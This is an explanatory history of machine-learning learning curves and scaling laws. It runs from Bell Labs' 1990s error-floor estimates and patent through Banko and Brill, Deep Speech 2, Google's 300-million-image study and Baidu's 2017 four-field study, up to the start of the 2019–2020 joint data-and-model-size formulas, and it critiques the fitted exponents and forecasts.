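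They applied this to a prediction problem at AT&T, whose long-distance network carried data between cities over paths that sometimes deteriorated. Engineers hoped to repair these paths before customers noticed. For each 15-minute interval, a database recorded the number of seconds with a few transmission errors, with many errors, and with lost synchronisation. Each training example covered 21 days of a path's history and was labelled "Trouble" if the path had a serious burst of errors in the following week, and "No-Trouble" otherwise.

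Three months of records gave 16,325 examples from about 900 paths. The researchers used 14,512 for training and 1,813 for testing, and kept all examples from the same path in the same set. About a third of the examples were "Trouble", so always predicting "No-Trouble" would have been wrong 33% of the time.

A linear classifier with about 200 weights had a training error of 28% and a test error of 32%, so its estimated floor, the average of the two, was 30%. The researchers then trained networks with 3 to 40 hidden units. The network with 5 hidden units had the lowest test error, 29%. Larger networks did worse on the test data as they began to memorise the training set, but the average of their training and test errors kept falling until it levelled off at 24% with about 30 units. For a classifier that compares each input with stored prototypes, the average levelled off at 25%. Cortes, Jackel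 and Chiang concluded that the data probably limited any learning machine to about 75% accuracy.

The estimated floor of 24% is right only if the training and test errors lie equally far from it. No network had a test error below 29%, so the 30-unit network must have had a training error of at most 19% for the two to average 24%. The estimate is therefore the midpoint of a gap at least ten points wide, and it depends heavily on the assumption of symmetry. The prototype classifier does not test this assumption, because its estimate comes from the same kind of average. The researchers had also reduced the 15-minute records to daily averages to keep the inputs small, so the limit may apply to the averages and not to the full records.

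The result was still useful to the engineers. If the estimate is right, a bigger network and unlimited data could only lower the error from 29% to about 25%, and a larger improvement would require better measurements of the paths.

### The patent

In October 1994, Cortes and Jackel applied for a patent on this procedure, and the US patent office granted it in November 1997 as number 5,684,929. In *Method and Apparatus for Determining the Limit on Learning Machine Accuracy* (Cortes and Jackel, 1997), they describe it as a loop:

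1. Train a learning machine on enough data that its training error is above zero.
2. Average its training and test errors.
3. Compare the average with that of the previous, smaller machine.
4. If the two differ by more than a chosen margin, preferably 5% to 10%, double the machine's capacity and repeat.

With a margin of 10%, for example, averages of 30%, 26% and 24.5% would end the loop at the third machine, because the last step changed the average by only about 6%. The final average is the estimated limit.

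The patent's 20 claims cover finding the limit that a dataset imposes, but none covers the 1993 method of forecasting a network's error on a larger training set. A related patent, *Method and apparatus for determining the accuracy limit of a learning machine* (Chiang, Cortes and colleagues, 1998), applies the procedure to failing network paths.

### Model size and training time

The Bell Labs researchers knew that larger networks could do better. LeCun and colleagues give these figures for three generations of LeNet, all trained on the set of 60,000 images and tested on 10,000 others:

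| Network | Free parameters | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | about 3,000 | 3 days | 1.7% |
| LeNet 4 | about 17,000 | 14 days | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5 | about 60,000 | 20 days | 0.9% |

They did not fit a curve to these results. The comparison would have been confounded because LeNet 4 took larger input images than LeNet 1, and LeNet 5 also trained on distorted copies of the digits. They observed that larger networks need larger training sets, but gave no formula for how much larger.

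Cortes and Jackel came closer to a law for model size in their patent. They assumed that a machine's error floor falls roughly in a straight line as its capacity grows, until the capacity matches the complexity of the task. They used this assumption to justify stopping the loop when the floor levelled off, not to predict the error of a larger network. The assumed relationship also differs from a power law, in which error keeps falling as capacity grows.

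None of these works gives a formula for error as a function of training compute. Cortes and colleagues used their method to save computing time by eliminating poor networks early. LeCun and colleagues measured training time in days on a Sparc 10 workstation and compared it across classifiers, but considered it "almost irrelevant to the customer", who would only run the finished network.

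## Large-data studies in language, speech and vision, 2001 to 2017

The Bell Labs researchers extrapolated learning curves to save computing time. Over the next two decades, others used the same formula to decide how many labelled examples to pay for. Meanwhile, teams at Microsoft, Baidu and Google trained on far more data than their fields normally used. They measured the results in different ways, and none proposed a general law.

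### Deciding how much data to collect

In *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (1999), Frey and Fisher fitted power laws to the learning curves of decision trees to estimate how much data an acceptable error rate would require and whether collecting more was worth the cost. Viering and Loog report that the power law fitted best on 12 of Frey and Fisher's 14 datasets, even though it had no term for the error floor.

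The method caught on in medicine, where each example may be a patient. Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, used it to plan studies of gene activity. *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* contains a typical fit, for a classifier of protein data from men and women:

error = 0.02 + 1.052 × n^(−0.597)

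For an error of 10%, the power-law part must fall to 0.08, which takes 75 samples. An error of 5% would take about 390.

Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, tested such forecasts more thoroughly. Two of their three datasets consisted of sentences about smoking from hospital discharge summaries. They fitted 568 curves to the early part of the data, giving more weight to the larger training sets, and compared each forecast with the accuracy they later measured. The typical error fell below one percentage point once they had between 80 and 560 labelled examples, depending on the dataset and on how they picked the examples. But they averaged every point on their curves over 100 repetitions, and a hospital labelling its records once would have a much noisier curve. Figueroa and colleagues reported that earlier forecasts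 by Mukherjee and colleagues, who had only 53 to 280 samples, were off by 1 to 7 points.

Biologists still use the method. The paper on *scClassify*, a program that identifies cell types, cites both the Bell Labs paper and Mukherjee and colleagues. Because a single power law sometimes fitted badly when samples were small, its developers fitted one power law to the small sample sizes and another to the large ones.

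### A billion words of text

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research wanted to build a better grammar checker. They considered new algorithms and more sophisticated features, but first tested the effect of training existing methods on much more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) describes the results.

The task was to fill in a missing word from the context of the sentence, choosing between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". Training data for this task needs no manual labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the correct answers. Banko and Brill collected a billion words from news articles, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times as much as anyone had used for the task before. They tested on a million words of the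 *Wall Street Journal* and kept that newspaper out of the training text.

They compared four learners. Three (winnow, the perceptron and naive Bayes) combined evidence from the surrounding words and their parts of speech. The fourth chose the word that had appeared most often between the same two neighbours in the training data.

The accuracy of all four learning methods, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill described the curves as "log-linear", meaning that they looked straight on a graph with a logarithmic scale for data and an ordinary scale for accuracy. Taken literally, the term describes a logarithmic curve, in which every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points. The Baidu researchers later reinterpreted the curves as power laws.

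Banko and Brill also printed the accuracies for two pairs of words. As the training data grew from a million to a billion words, the error fell from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% for "among" and "between". If the error floor is zero, the exponents are about 0.16 and 0.09. Both are far below the Bell Labs exponents and within the range that Baidu later measured, although two points per pair are too few to rule out a floor above zero and a larger exponent.

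### Why a million words had seemed enough

Most language researchers at the time trained on a million words or less. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill show why this looked reasonable. They plotted a learning curve up to a million words with data on a linear scale, and it seemed to be levelling off. Researchers had seen similar curves for programs that analyse sentence structure. But the right-hand half of such a graph covers only one doubling of the data, so steady improvement with each doubling looks like a plateau.

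Researchers had also drawn wrong conclusions about which methods were best because their datasets were small. The simple memory-based learner was among the best when trained on a million words but the worst when trained on a billion. Trained on 10 million words, it beat every other learner trained on one million. Combining the votes of several learners, a popular way to raise accuracy, worked with small training sets but lowered accuracy with the largest ones.

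Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the mistakes that winnow still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had not appeared in training, so more text might have helped. In 42%, the nearby words did not settle the question, as in "It's like you're king of the hill", and more text would not have helped without better features. The other 1% were errors in the newspaper. The last two groups give a rough estimate of the error floor, without any curve fitting, of a little over two fifths of the remaining error.

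They concluded that the field should put more effort into building large labelled collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. For most tasks, that would mean paying people to label data. They calculated that checking part-of-speech labels on a billion words, at 5.5 seconds per word and $10 an hour, would cost about $15 million. Tools that did not yet exist would reduce the cost to about $2 million if they could find the 5% of labels that were wrong, and to $200,000 if each correction also fixed nine similar errors.

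### Language models at four data sizes

Another Microsoft researcher, Goodman (2001), measured the effect of data on language models, the kind of model that OpenAI studied in 2020. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports results for n-gram models trained on 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 284 million words of business news. These models estimate the probability of the next word by counting how often it followed the same few words in the training text. Goodman scored them by cross-entropy in bits per word. Kaplan and colleagues later used the same loss, but in different units and per token rather than per word.

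Goodman used the four sizes to test which refinements would still help as datasets grew. Grouping similar words together, so the model could treat "Tuesday" like "Wednesday", improved the score by about 0.2 bits on the smallest dataset but only 0.1 on the largest. Separate models for different types of sentence helped more as the data grew, improving the score by 0.1 bits at 100,000 words and nearly 0.3 at 284 million. Looking at more than the two previous words hardly helped with 100,000 words, but looking at up to six gave small gains with the full dataset.

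A researcher could have drawn a learning curve through these results, but Goodman was interested in the gaps between methods. Goodman also compared n-gram models with an early neural language model by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, but at a single data size. Goodman's best n-gram model was only about 2% better, and Goodman thought the neural approach was very promising.

### Speech recognition from 120 to 12,000 hours

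Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory measured a learning curve for a large neural network while building a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of their English recordings. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The last column of this table is a power law with a floor of 5.6% and an exponent of 0.46, for comparison with the ordinary recordings:

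| Hours of training speech | Error, ordinary recordings | Error, noisy recordings | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% | 8.5% |

Amodei and colleagues found that the error fell by more than half when the data grew from 120 to 1,200 hours, and by about 40% from 1,200 to 12,000 hours. They wrote that the error falls as a power law, by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data, but their results bend away from the straight line that a power law gives on logarithmic axes.

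A floor explains the bend well for the ordinary recordings. Three of the five results determine the curve in the last column, which comes within 0.1 points of the other two results. A similar curve for the noisy recordings misses by up to 1.4 points.

Some of that floor probably came from the size of the network. Amodei and colleagues also increased the number of parameters in one type of network from 18 million to 100 million, and the error on ordinary recordings fell from 10.6% to 7.8%. They had measured the effects of both data and model size on the same task, but they reported them separately and fitted no formula to either. They took the results as a reason to collect more speech, and suspected that a greater variety of speakers, microphones and background noise would help more than extra hours of the same kind. Dario Amodei, who later co-wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper, has traced his interest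 in scaling to this period at Baidu.

### Three hundred million images

The standard training set for image recognition was still ImageNet, with about a million labelled photographs, although networks had become much larger and processors much more powerful since its release. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software had labelled them from web signals, and about 20% of the labels were wrong.

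Sun and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million of these images, then trained each one further on a smaller dataset for another task, such as locating objects in photographs. They scored object location by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a network finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. They reported that the score rose logarithmically with the number of images in the first stage.

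The horizontal axis showed the amount of data for one task and the vertical axis showed performance on another, so this was not a learning curve in the usual sense. Every network went through its images four times, so the one with 300 million images trained for 30 times as many steps as the one with 10 million. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more images from the effect of more computation.

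Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data, because they had chosen their training settings from experience with a million images and had stopped the largest run, which took two months on 50 processors, while it was still improving. The large collection also helped the deeper network more. Compared with training on ImageNet, it raised the object-detection score by 3 points for a network with 152 layers but by less than 2 for one with 50. An earlier study of 100 million Flickr photographs had found a plateau, which Sun and colleagues attributed mainly to its smaller networks and partly to its noisier labels.

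### Telling a logarithm from a power law

Viering and Loog doubt that the growth was really logarithmic. A score with a maximum of 100 can't keep rising by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in data. But over a 30-fold range, a logarithm and a shallow power law are almost the same curve. The reason is that a power of n can be written as an exponential:

n^(−β) = exp(−β × ln n) ≈ 1 − β × ln n

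The approximation on the right is logarithmic, and it is close when β × ln n is well below 1. For an exponent of 0.03 and a 30-fold increase in data, β × ln n is only about 0.1.

Sun and colleagues' own numbers show how little separates the formulas. On object detection, the network scored 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million. Each column of this table is a curve through those two results. The power laws describe the distance from the best possible score, which is 100 in one column and 50 in the other:

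| Images | Logarithm | Power law, limit of 100 | Power law, limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29.6 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| 30 million | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| 100 million | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| 300 million | 36.8 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 30 billion | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| 3 trillion | 56.4 | 53.1 | 46.3 |

Within the range that Sun and colleagues measured, the three curves never differ by more than 0.6 points, a gap that random variation between training runs could hide. Yet the two power laws have exponents of 0.03 and 0.14, and with 3 trillion images the forecasts differ by up to 10 points.

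A logarithm and a power law are easier to tell apart when the data cover a wider range or the curve is steeper. In the speech results, the error fell by 15.4 points between 120 and 1,200 hours. On a logarithmic curve, it would fall by another 15.4 points by 12,000 hours, to below zero, so a logarithm is clearly wrong there. Banko and Brill's data covered a thousandfold range, but their curves were shallow. Halfway along the logarithmic scale, at about 32 million words, a logarithm and a power law drawn through the two printed results for "among" and "between" give errors of 14.0% and 13.3%. That difference is hard to see on a graph whose accuracy scale runs from 70% to 100%.

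### Why nobody proposed a general law

The large-data studies are good evidence that the standard datasets were too small, since performance in text, speech and images kept improving well past the usual amount of data. The studies are weaker evidence for any particular formula, because the researchers mostly judged the shape of a curve by eye, and none used the smaller runs to predict the largest. The researchers who planned medical studies did test their predictions, but on a few thousand examples at most and with simpler classifiers than the networks used for speech and images.

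The studies variously plotted accuracy, bits per word, word error rate and average precision. Their curves look alike only when converted to error or loss and plotted on logarithmic axes, and the researchers had little reason to do this for the decisions they faced. Banko and Brill needed to know whether to invest in text or algorithms, and Goodman needed to know which refinements to keep. For both purposes, it was enough to see that a curve was still rising or that two curves crossed.

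Researchers in each field also paid little attention to work in the others. Sun and colleagues cite 44 works, but not the Bell Labs paper, Banko and Brill or *Deep Speech 2*, which had reported a power law for a large neural network less than two years earlier. The theory of the time also gave researchers no reason to look for a connection, since it predicted steeper curves. One laboratory at Baidu, however, had people working on several kinds of data. Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, who had both co-written *Deep Speech 2* there, later measured learning curves in four fields with the same method.

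## Baidu's 2017 study of scaling in four fields

The Baidu study grew out of the laboratory's work on speech. In a 2024 podcast interview, Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, Greg Diamos recalls that his colleague Jesse Engel ran experiments varying all the settings of the speech recogniser. One experiment suggested a simple relationship between the system's accuracy, the amount of training data and the size of the network. Diamos later led about 40 researchers, who spent about a year trying to reproduce the result on other tasks and "absolutely could not break it".

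In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published a study of machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They applied the same procedure to all four fields, increasing the size of the network along with the amount of data. The study used about 50 years of processing time on GPUs, the chips that most laboratories use to train networks.

### From shuffled data to a fitted line

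The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a leading network design and a dataset so large that a hundredth or a thousandth of it is still enough for useful experiments.
2. Shuffle the dataset so that every portion has the same mix of examples. Take portions of about 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, doubling each time.
3. Set aside one validation set that shares no examples with any portion, and score every network on it.
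4. Remove regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay that limit how closely a network can fit its training data.
5. Train networks of many sizes on the smallest portion and keep the one with the lowest validation error.
6. For the next portion, guess how much larger the best network will be, train a range of sizes around that guess and keep the best. Repeat up to the largest portion.
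7. Plot the lowest error against the size of the portion on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line.

The fourth step matters because a large network under heavy regularisation can behave like a smaller one, which would hide how large a network each portion needs. Hestness and colleagues made an exception for translation, where they kept dropout, which switches off random units during training. They had tested translation without it and found similar exponents.

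The sixth step took most of the work. Settings that suit a small portion of the data often fail on a large one, so in most cases the researchers also searched over the learning rate, which sets how far each training update changes the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update.

### The exponents

The language and speech networks were all recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the recurrent highway network are two recurrent designs. For images, the researchers used ResNets, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers.

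| Task | Network | Measure | Exponent | Reduction per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8.5% |
| Next word | LSTM | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 4.5% |
| Next word | Recurrent highway | Cross-entropy | 0.070 | 4.7% |
| Next character | Recurrent highway | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6.3% |
| Images | ResNet | Wrong first choice | 0.309 | 19% |
| Images | ResNet | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | 22% |
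| Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 19% |
| Speech | Attention model | Wrong characters | 0.296 | 19% |

Doubling the data therefore cuts a word model's loss by about 4.5% and an image classifier's error by about 19%. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much data, would lower the word model's loss by 37% and the image classifier's error by 88%, if the lines stayed straight that far.

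All these exponents are well below the 0.5 or 1 that most theorists had derived. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure the exponent for each task, and suspected that it depends on the structure of the problem.

The exponent also depends on how the researchers score the answers. The same image classifiers, trained on the same data, had an exponent of 0.309 when the researchers counted only the network's first choice, but 0.488 when they counted an answer as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the network's top five. Comparisons between fields are therefore safest when they use the same measure. Measured by cross-entropy, language models still improve much more slowly than image classifiers, with exponents of 0.066 to 0.094 compared with 0.350.

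### Runs that drifted off the line

The networks trained on the largest portions of the data often did worse than the line predicted. The language models were trained on parts of a standard collection of about a billion words, and the gap first appeared at 10% of the collection for word models and 2% for character models. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched more thoroughly for better ones. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models ended up on the line or just above it.

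They recommended this as a way to find faults. If a run lands above the line, something is probably wrong with the data, the design or the settings.

The advice makes sense, but it weakens the evidence for the line. The points on the line are real, because better settings can't give a network a loss it is incapable of reaching. But the researchers searched hardest where the results departed from a power law. For points that stayed above the line, nobody can tell whether the settings were still poor or the curve was starting to bend towards a floor. Hestness and colleagues could not always search further, because the largest networks ran out of GPU memory and the longest runs took six weeks.

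Despite the word "predictable" in the paper's title, the Baidu researchers did not report fitting the line to small runs and then checking its forecast against a larger run left out of the fit. The Bell Labs researchers had done this for one network in 1993. The Baidu study offers much broader evidence that the curves are straight, over at least a hundredfold range of data, but it does not measure forecasting error.

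### Why the curve for one network flattens

In the speech experiments, Hestness and colleagues also plotted curves for Deep Speech 2 networks of fixed size. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the overall trend up to much larger amounts of audio.

The two smaller networks had run out of capacity and reached their own error floors. The researchers' main curves use the best network at each data size, so they switch to a larger network before the smaller one levels off. These curves can stay straight until the data or computing power runs out, or the error nears a floor set by the task.

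The translation results show how much this choice affects the exponent. The researchers fitted power laws with a floor for networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters and got exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The curve through the best networks had an exponent of only 0.128, which seems to suggest that growing the network makes learning slower.

The larger exponents of the individual networks' curves apply only to the error above each network's floor. Where the floor makes up two thirds of the total error, a curve with an exponent of 0.36 is only as steep as a straight line with an exponent of 0.12. The formula for the curve through the best networks has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole error.

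The 0.128 is also the least certain number in the table. The translation dataset had only 4.5 million sentence pairs, and even the best networks deviated from the trend when trained on the largest portions of it. Hestness and colleagues gave 0.128 as the value they expected from extending the trend.

### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve of a real task into three regions:

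- **Small data:** the network has too few examples to do better than guessing, and the curve is flat.
- **Power law:** each new example helps, and the error falls along a straight line on logarithmic axes.
- **Irreducible error:** the curve flattens again near the task's own error floor, which larger networks cannot lower.

The image experiments show the first region clearly. The researchers trained networks on between 1 and 800 photographs from each of 1,000 classes. With fewer than about 25 per class, the networks were wrong about 99.9% of the time, no better than random guessing. A team that trained only on 5 and 10 images per class would have concluded that more data didn't help.

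The researchers had seen the third region only on toy problems. As far as they could tell, none of their real tasks had reached it, so they fitted straight lines without a floor. They suggested using human performance as a guide to where the floor might lie. If people make fewer mistakes than the network with the same information, the network can still improve.

### Better designs moved the line but not its slope

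Hestness and colleagues found that new network designs changed the height of the curve without changing its steepness. Word models with four LSTM layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, but both improved at the same rate as the data grew. Recurrent highway networks had nearly the same exponent as LSTMs. The two speech recognisers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296, although they worked quite differently.

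The same was true of two methods for adjusting the weights during training. Character models had an exponent of 0.0936 with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, and 0.0954 with Adam, a newer one. Adam lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size. Because the curve is so shallow, stochastic gradient descent would need about 1.7 times as much data to match that improvement.

If this holds generally, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a fixed factor, and only a change in slope would be equivalent to a factor that grows with the data. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had found nothing that changed the slope, and suggested that others try filtering the data or adding altered copies of examples.

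Their evidence for such a broad claim was narrow. They compared recurrent networks only with each other, and tested only one family of designs for images and one for translation. They did not test the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced six months earlier and which soon replaced recurrent networks in language modelling.

*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested the claim on translation with up to 512 million sentence pairs, over a hundred times as many as Baidu had. It compared a standard transformer, a hybrid that used a transformer to read the sentence and an LSTM to write the translation, and a transformer trained as a language model. The same exponent fitted all three. At an exponent of 0.25, a design whose loss is 5% higher needs about 22% more data to catch up, whatever the target loss.

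They also tried the kind of data change that the Baidu researchers had suggested. Neither filtering out poor translations nor adding random noise changed the exponent much. Training on sentences that another model had translated made it significantly worse, so in this experiment the source of the data changed the exponent.

Bansal and colleagues consider their exponents, 0.25 to 0.3, similar to Baidu's. They are close to the exponents for Baidu's fixed-size networks (0.30 and 0.36), but they do not confirm Baidu's exponent of 0.128. The comparison with fixed-size networks is reasonable because the formula Bansal and colleagues use also includes a limit for each network's capacity.

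Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size as language models and plotted loss against training compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the two curves had the same slope, the multiple would have been the same at both losses.

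As Baidu had found, other changes in their experiments did not change the slope. These included replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam and adding a set of four improvements researchers had made to the transformer since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues used small networks, with at most 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might improve the LSTM's slope. They also measured slopes against compute, whereas Baidu measured them against data, so both results can be right. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the Baidu researchers' rule holds for most improvements but not for the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which mattered most to language models after 2017.

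### How the best network grew

Because they searched for the best network at every data size, Hestness and colleagues could also plot its number of parameters against the amount of data. This gave a second set of power laws, in which a larger exponent means that the network has to grow faster:

| Task | Network | Exponent for best size | Growth in parameters per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|
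| Images | ResNet | 0.57 | 49% |
| Next word | LSTM with 2 layers, recurrent highway | 0.69 | 61% |
| Next word | LSTM with 4 layers | 0.78 | 72% |
| Next character | Recurrent highway, gradient descent | 0.78 | 72% |
| Next character | Recurrent highway, Adam | 0.92 | 89% |

The size of the best network always grew more slowly than the dataset. The researchers had expected it to grow as a power of dataset size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1. If the exponent were above 1, the network would eventually need more parameters than there were examples, and it could store the whole dataset. If the exponent were below 0.5, theoretical limits on how much a network of a given size can learn imply that the network would lack the capacity to represent what the data contained.

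The last row shows a drawback of Adam that the learning curve does not show. Adam lowered the loss by 5%, but the best networks trained with it needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. For speech, the researchers had tried too few sizes to give a reliable exponent.

"Best" here means the lowest validation error on a given amount of data, however much compute that takes. Without regularisation, a network that is too large memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, so an intermediate model size works best for each portion of the data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute faces a different problem, to which OpenAI and DeepMind later found different answers.

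The researchers looked for the same pattern in older work. Banko and Brill had plotted the size of what their learners stored against the number of training words, and described the growth as "log-linear". Unlike their accuracy graph, this graph has logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line represents a power law. Hestness and colleagues estimated the exponent at about 0.72 for two of the learners, so a thousand times as much text made them about 145 times as large.

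This is very close to the 0.69 for word models, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. Banko and Brill's memory-based learner grew because it stored pairs of neighbouring words, so its size depended on how often new pairs appeared in English text rather than on a search for the best size.

### What the curves were for

Hestness and colleagues wanted the curves to help with practical decisions. One of their suggestions was that teams compare designs on small datasets and scale up the winner. They reasoned that the designs' learning curves were parallel, so the best design on a small dataset would still be the best on a larger one. This contradicts the 1993 argument of Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs, who extrapolated learning curves because a small trial can pick the wrong network.

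Both can be right, because the Bell Labs networks had a fixed size, so the error of each levelled off at its own minimum and the curves could cross, whereas at Baidu every design grew with the data. But the proposal depends on equal slopes, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design with a better slope may look unimpressive in a small trial. A trial may also use too little data. Hestness and colleagues found that a badly initialised network can do no better than guessing on a dataset from which a well-initialised one learns, and they had no general method for deciding how much data is enough.

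The results could also guide hardware design. If error falls predictably with more data and larger networks, designers can predict the benefit of a faster chip, which lets a team train a larger network on more data in the same time. They could judge shortcuts such as low-precision arithmetic, which speeds up training but makes the network less accurate. The researchers suggested that a loss of accuracy of up to 20% might be easy to recover by training a larger network on more data.

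Their exponents show that this depends on the task. Suppose a shortcut raises the error by 20%. To make up for it, an image classifier would need 1.8 times as much data and a correspondingly larger network, which takes about 2.5 times the computation. A word model would need 16 times the data and about 110 times the computation. If the shortcut made a chip five times as fast, training to the original error would take less time for the image classifier but more for the word model.

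### The cost of beating human accuracy

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the curves to work out what it would take to reach much more ambitious targets, which they set with the help of experts in each field. For every task, they extended the learning curve to the target to find the amount of data, then used the second power law to find the size of the network. The last column is the time for one pass through the data on a single chip similar to Nvidia's V100, a leading processor of the time, if it had unlimited memory:

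| Task | Best result then | Target | Data needed | Parameters needed | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 100 times | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Next character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 971 times | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750 times | 18.9 billion | over 40 years |
| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | 33 times | 727 million | 93 days |
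| Images | 19.4% | 5% | 81 times | 732 million | 84 days |

(Nats and bits are units of cross-entropy. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Images and speech looked feasible, since about 100 chips could bring a pass down to less than a day. Language looked much harder. The authors worked through the word model in detail to see how close they could get to one pass a week. A version of the network that needed less computation reduced the estimated time for a pass on one chip to 2,707 days, but a more realistic model of how the chip moves data in and out of memory raised the estimate to 4,671 days.

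Splitting each batch of examples among 1,024 chips would take 6.2 days per pass, but each chip would need about 126 gigabytes of memory, and the best chips had only 32. The solution was to make 512 copies of the network and spread each copy over four chips. That required 2,048 chips and 7.2 days per pass, with the chips doing useful arithmetic at only 14.5% of their full speed.

The researchers concluded that chip designers should provide much more memory and larger on-chip caches, which hold data close to the arithmetic units. Designers were mostly adding arithmetic speed instead, because image networks could use it. The advice applied specifically to recurrent networks, so it became less relevant when language researchers switched to transformers.

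The language forecasts have a more basic problem. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos chose targets close to the lowest plausible value for the entropy of English, which is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the language itself. This entropy sets a floor on the loss, but the line they extended to reach their targets has no floor. If the floor for word models is 2.48 nats, only 26% of the loss of 3.37 is above it, and a measured slope of 0.066 implies an exponent of about 0.25 for that part. A hundred times as much data would then lower the loss to about 2.76, and no amount would lower it to 2.48. The forecasts for images and speech may have the same problem, but their targets were not so explicitly close to a floor.

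### A law for compute that nobody drew

By 2019 the Baidu researchers had almost everything they needed for a law relating loss to training compute. They knew how loss fell and how the size of the best network grew as data increased. In the 2019 paper they also calculated that training a character model on a sequence of 150 characters took about 900 operations per parameter, or about six per parameter per character. Kaplan and colleagues used the same figure of six in 2020.

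In *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, a conference talk summary, Hestness (2018) had also reported that larger networks need fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, and that training time therefore stays roughly constant as the network grows.

The first three results can be combined to show how loss falls with compute. For word models, the best model size grows as data^0.69, so the compute for one pass through the data grows as data^1.69. Loss scales as data^(−0.066), so the exponent for compute is 0.066/1.69, or about 0.039. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for image classifiers.

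The Baidu researchers calculated the compute needed for particular targets but did not plot or fit loss against compute. A developer could not have used the combined formula to find the best way to use a given amount of compute, because the researchers had chosen each network to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of data. A network of a different size, trained on a different amount of data, might have reached the same loss with less compute.

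## OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models

Baidu's formulas described only the best network for each amount of data, so they could not be used to predict the error of a network half that size, or of the same network with twice the data. Predictions like these require a single formula that includes both network size and the amount of data. In September 2019 a group based mainly at MIT published one for image classifiers and language models. In January 2020 OpenAI published a similar one for language models, together with a law for training compute and a rule for allocating it.

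### One formula for data and model size

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, modelled the error as two power laws and a floor:

error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + floor

Here n is the number of training examples and m is the number of parameters. In a small network, the second term is large and does not shrink as the data grows, so the learning curve flattens, as Baidu's curves for small speech networks did. On a small dataset, the first term does not shrink as the network grows, so a bigger network stops helping.

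For tiny networks and datasets, this sum would rise far above the error of random guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore added a correction. If e is the sum and g is the error of a random guess, the full formula is:

error = g × e / √(e² + η²)

The error is close to g when e is far above the constant η, and proportional to e when e is far below η.

They tested the formula on six image datasets, from 5,640 pictures of textures to the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, and on three text datasets of 0.9 million to 100 million words. For each dataset, they trained networks at 42 to 49 combinations of network size and data size. The formula has at most six constants to fit, and its estimates for combinations left out of the fit were off by less than 1% on average, with a standard deviation below 5%.

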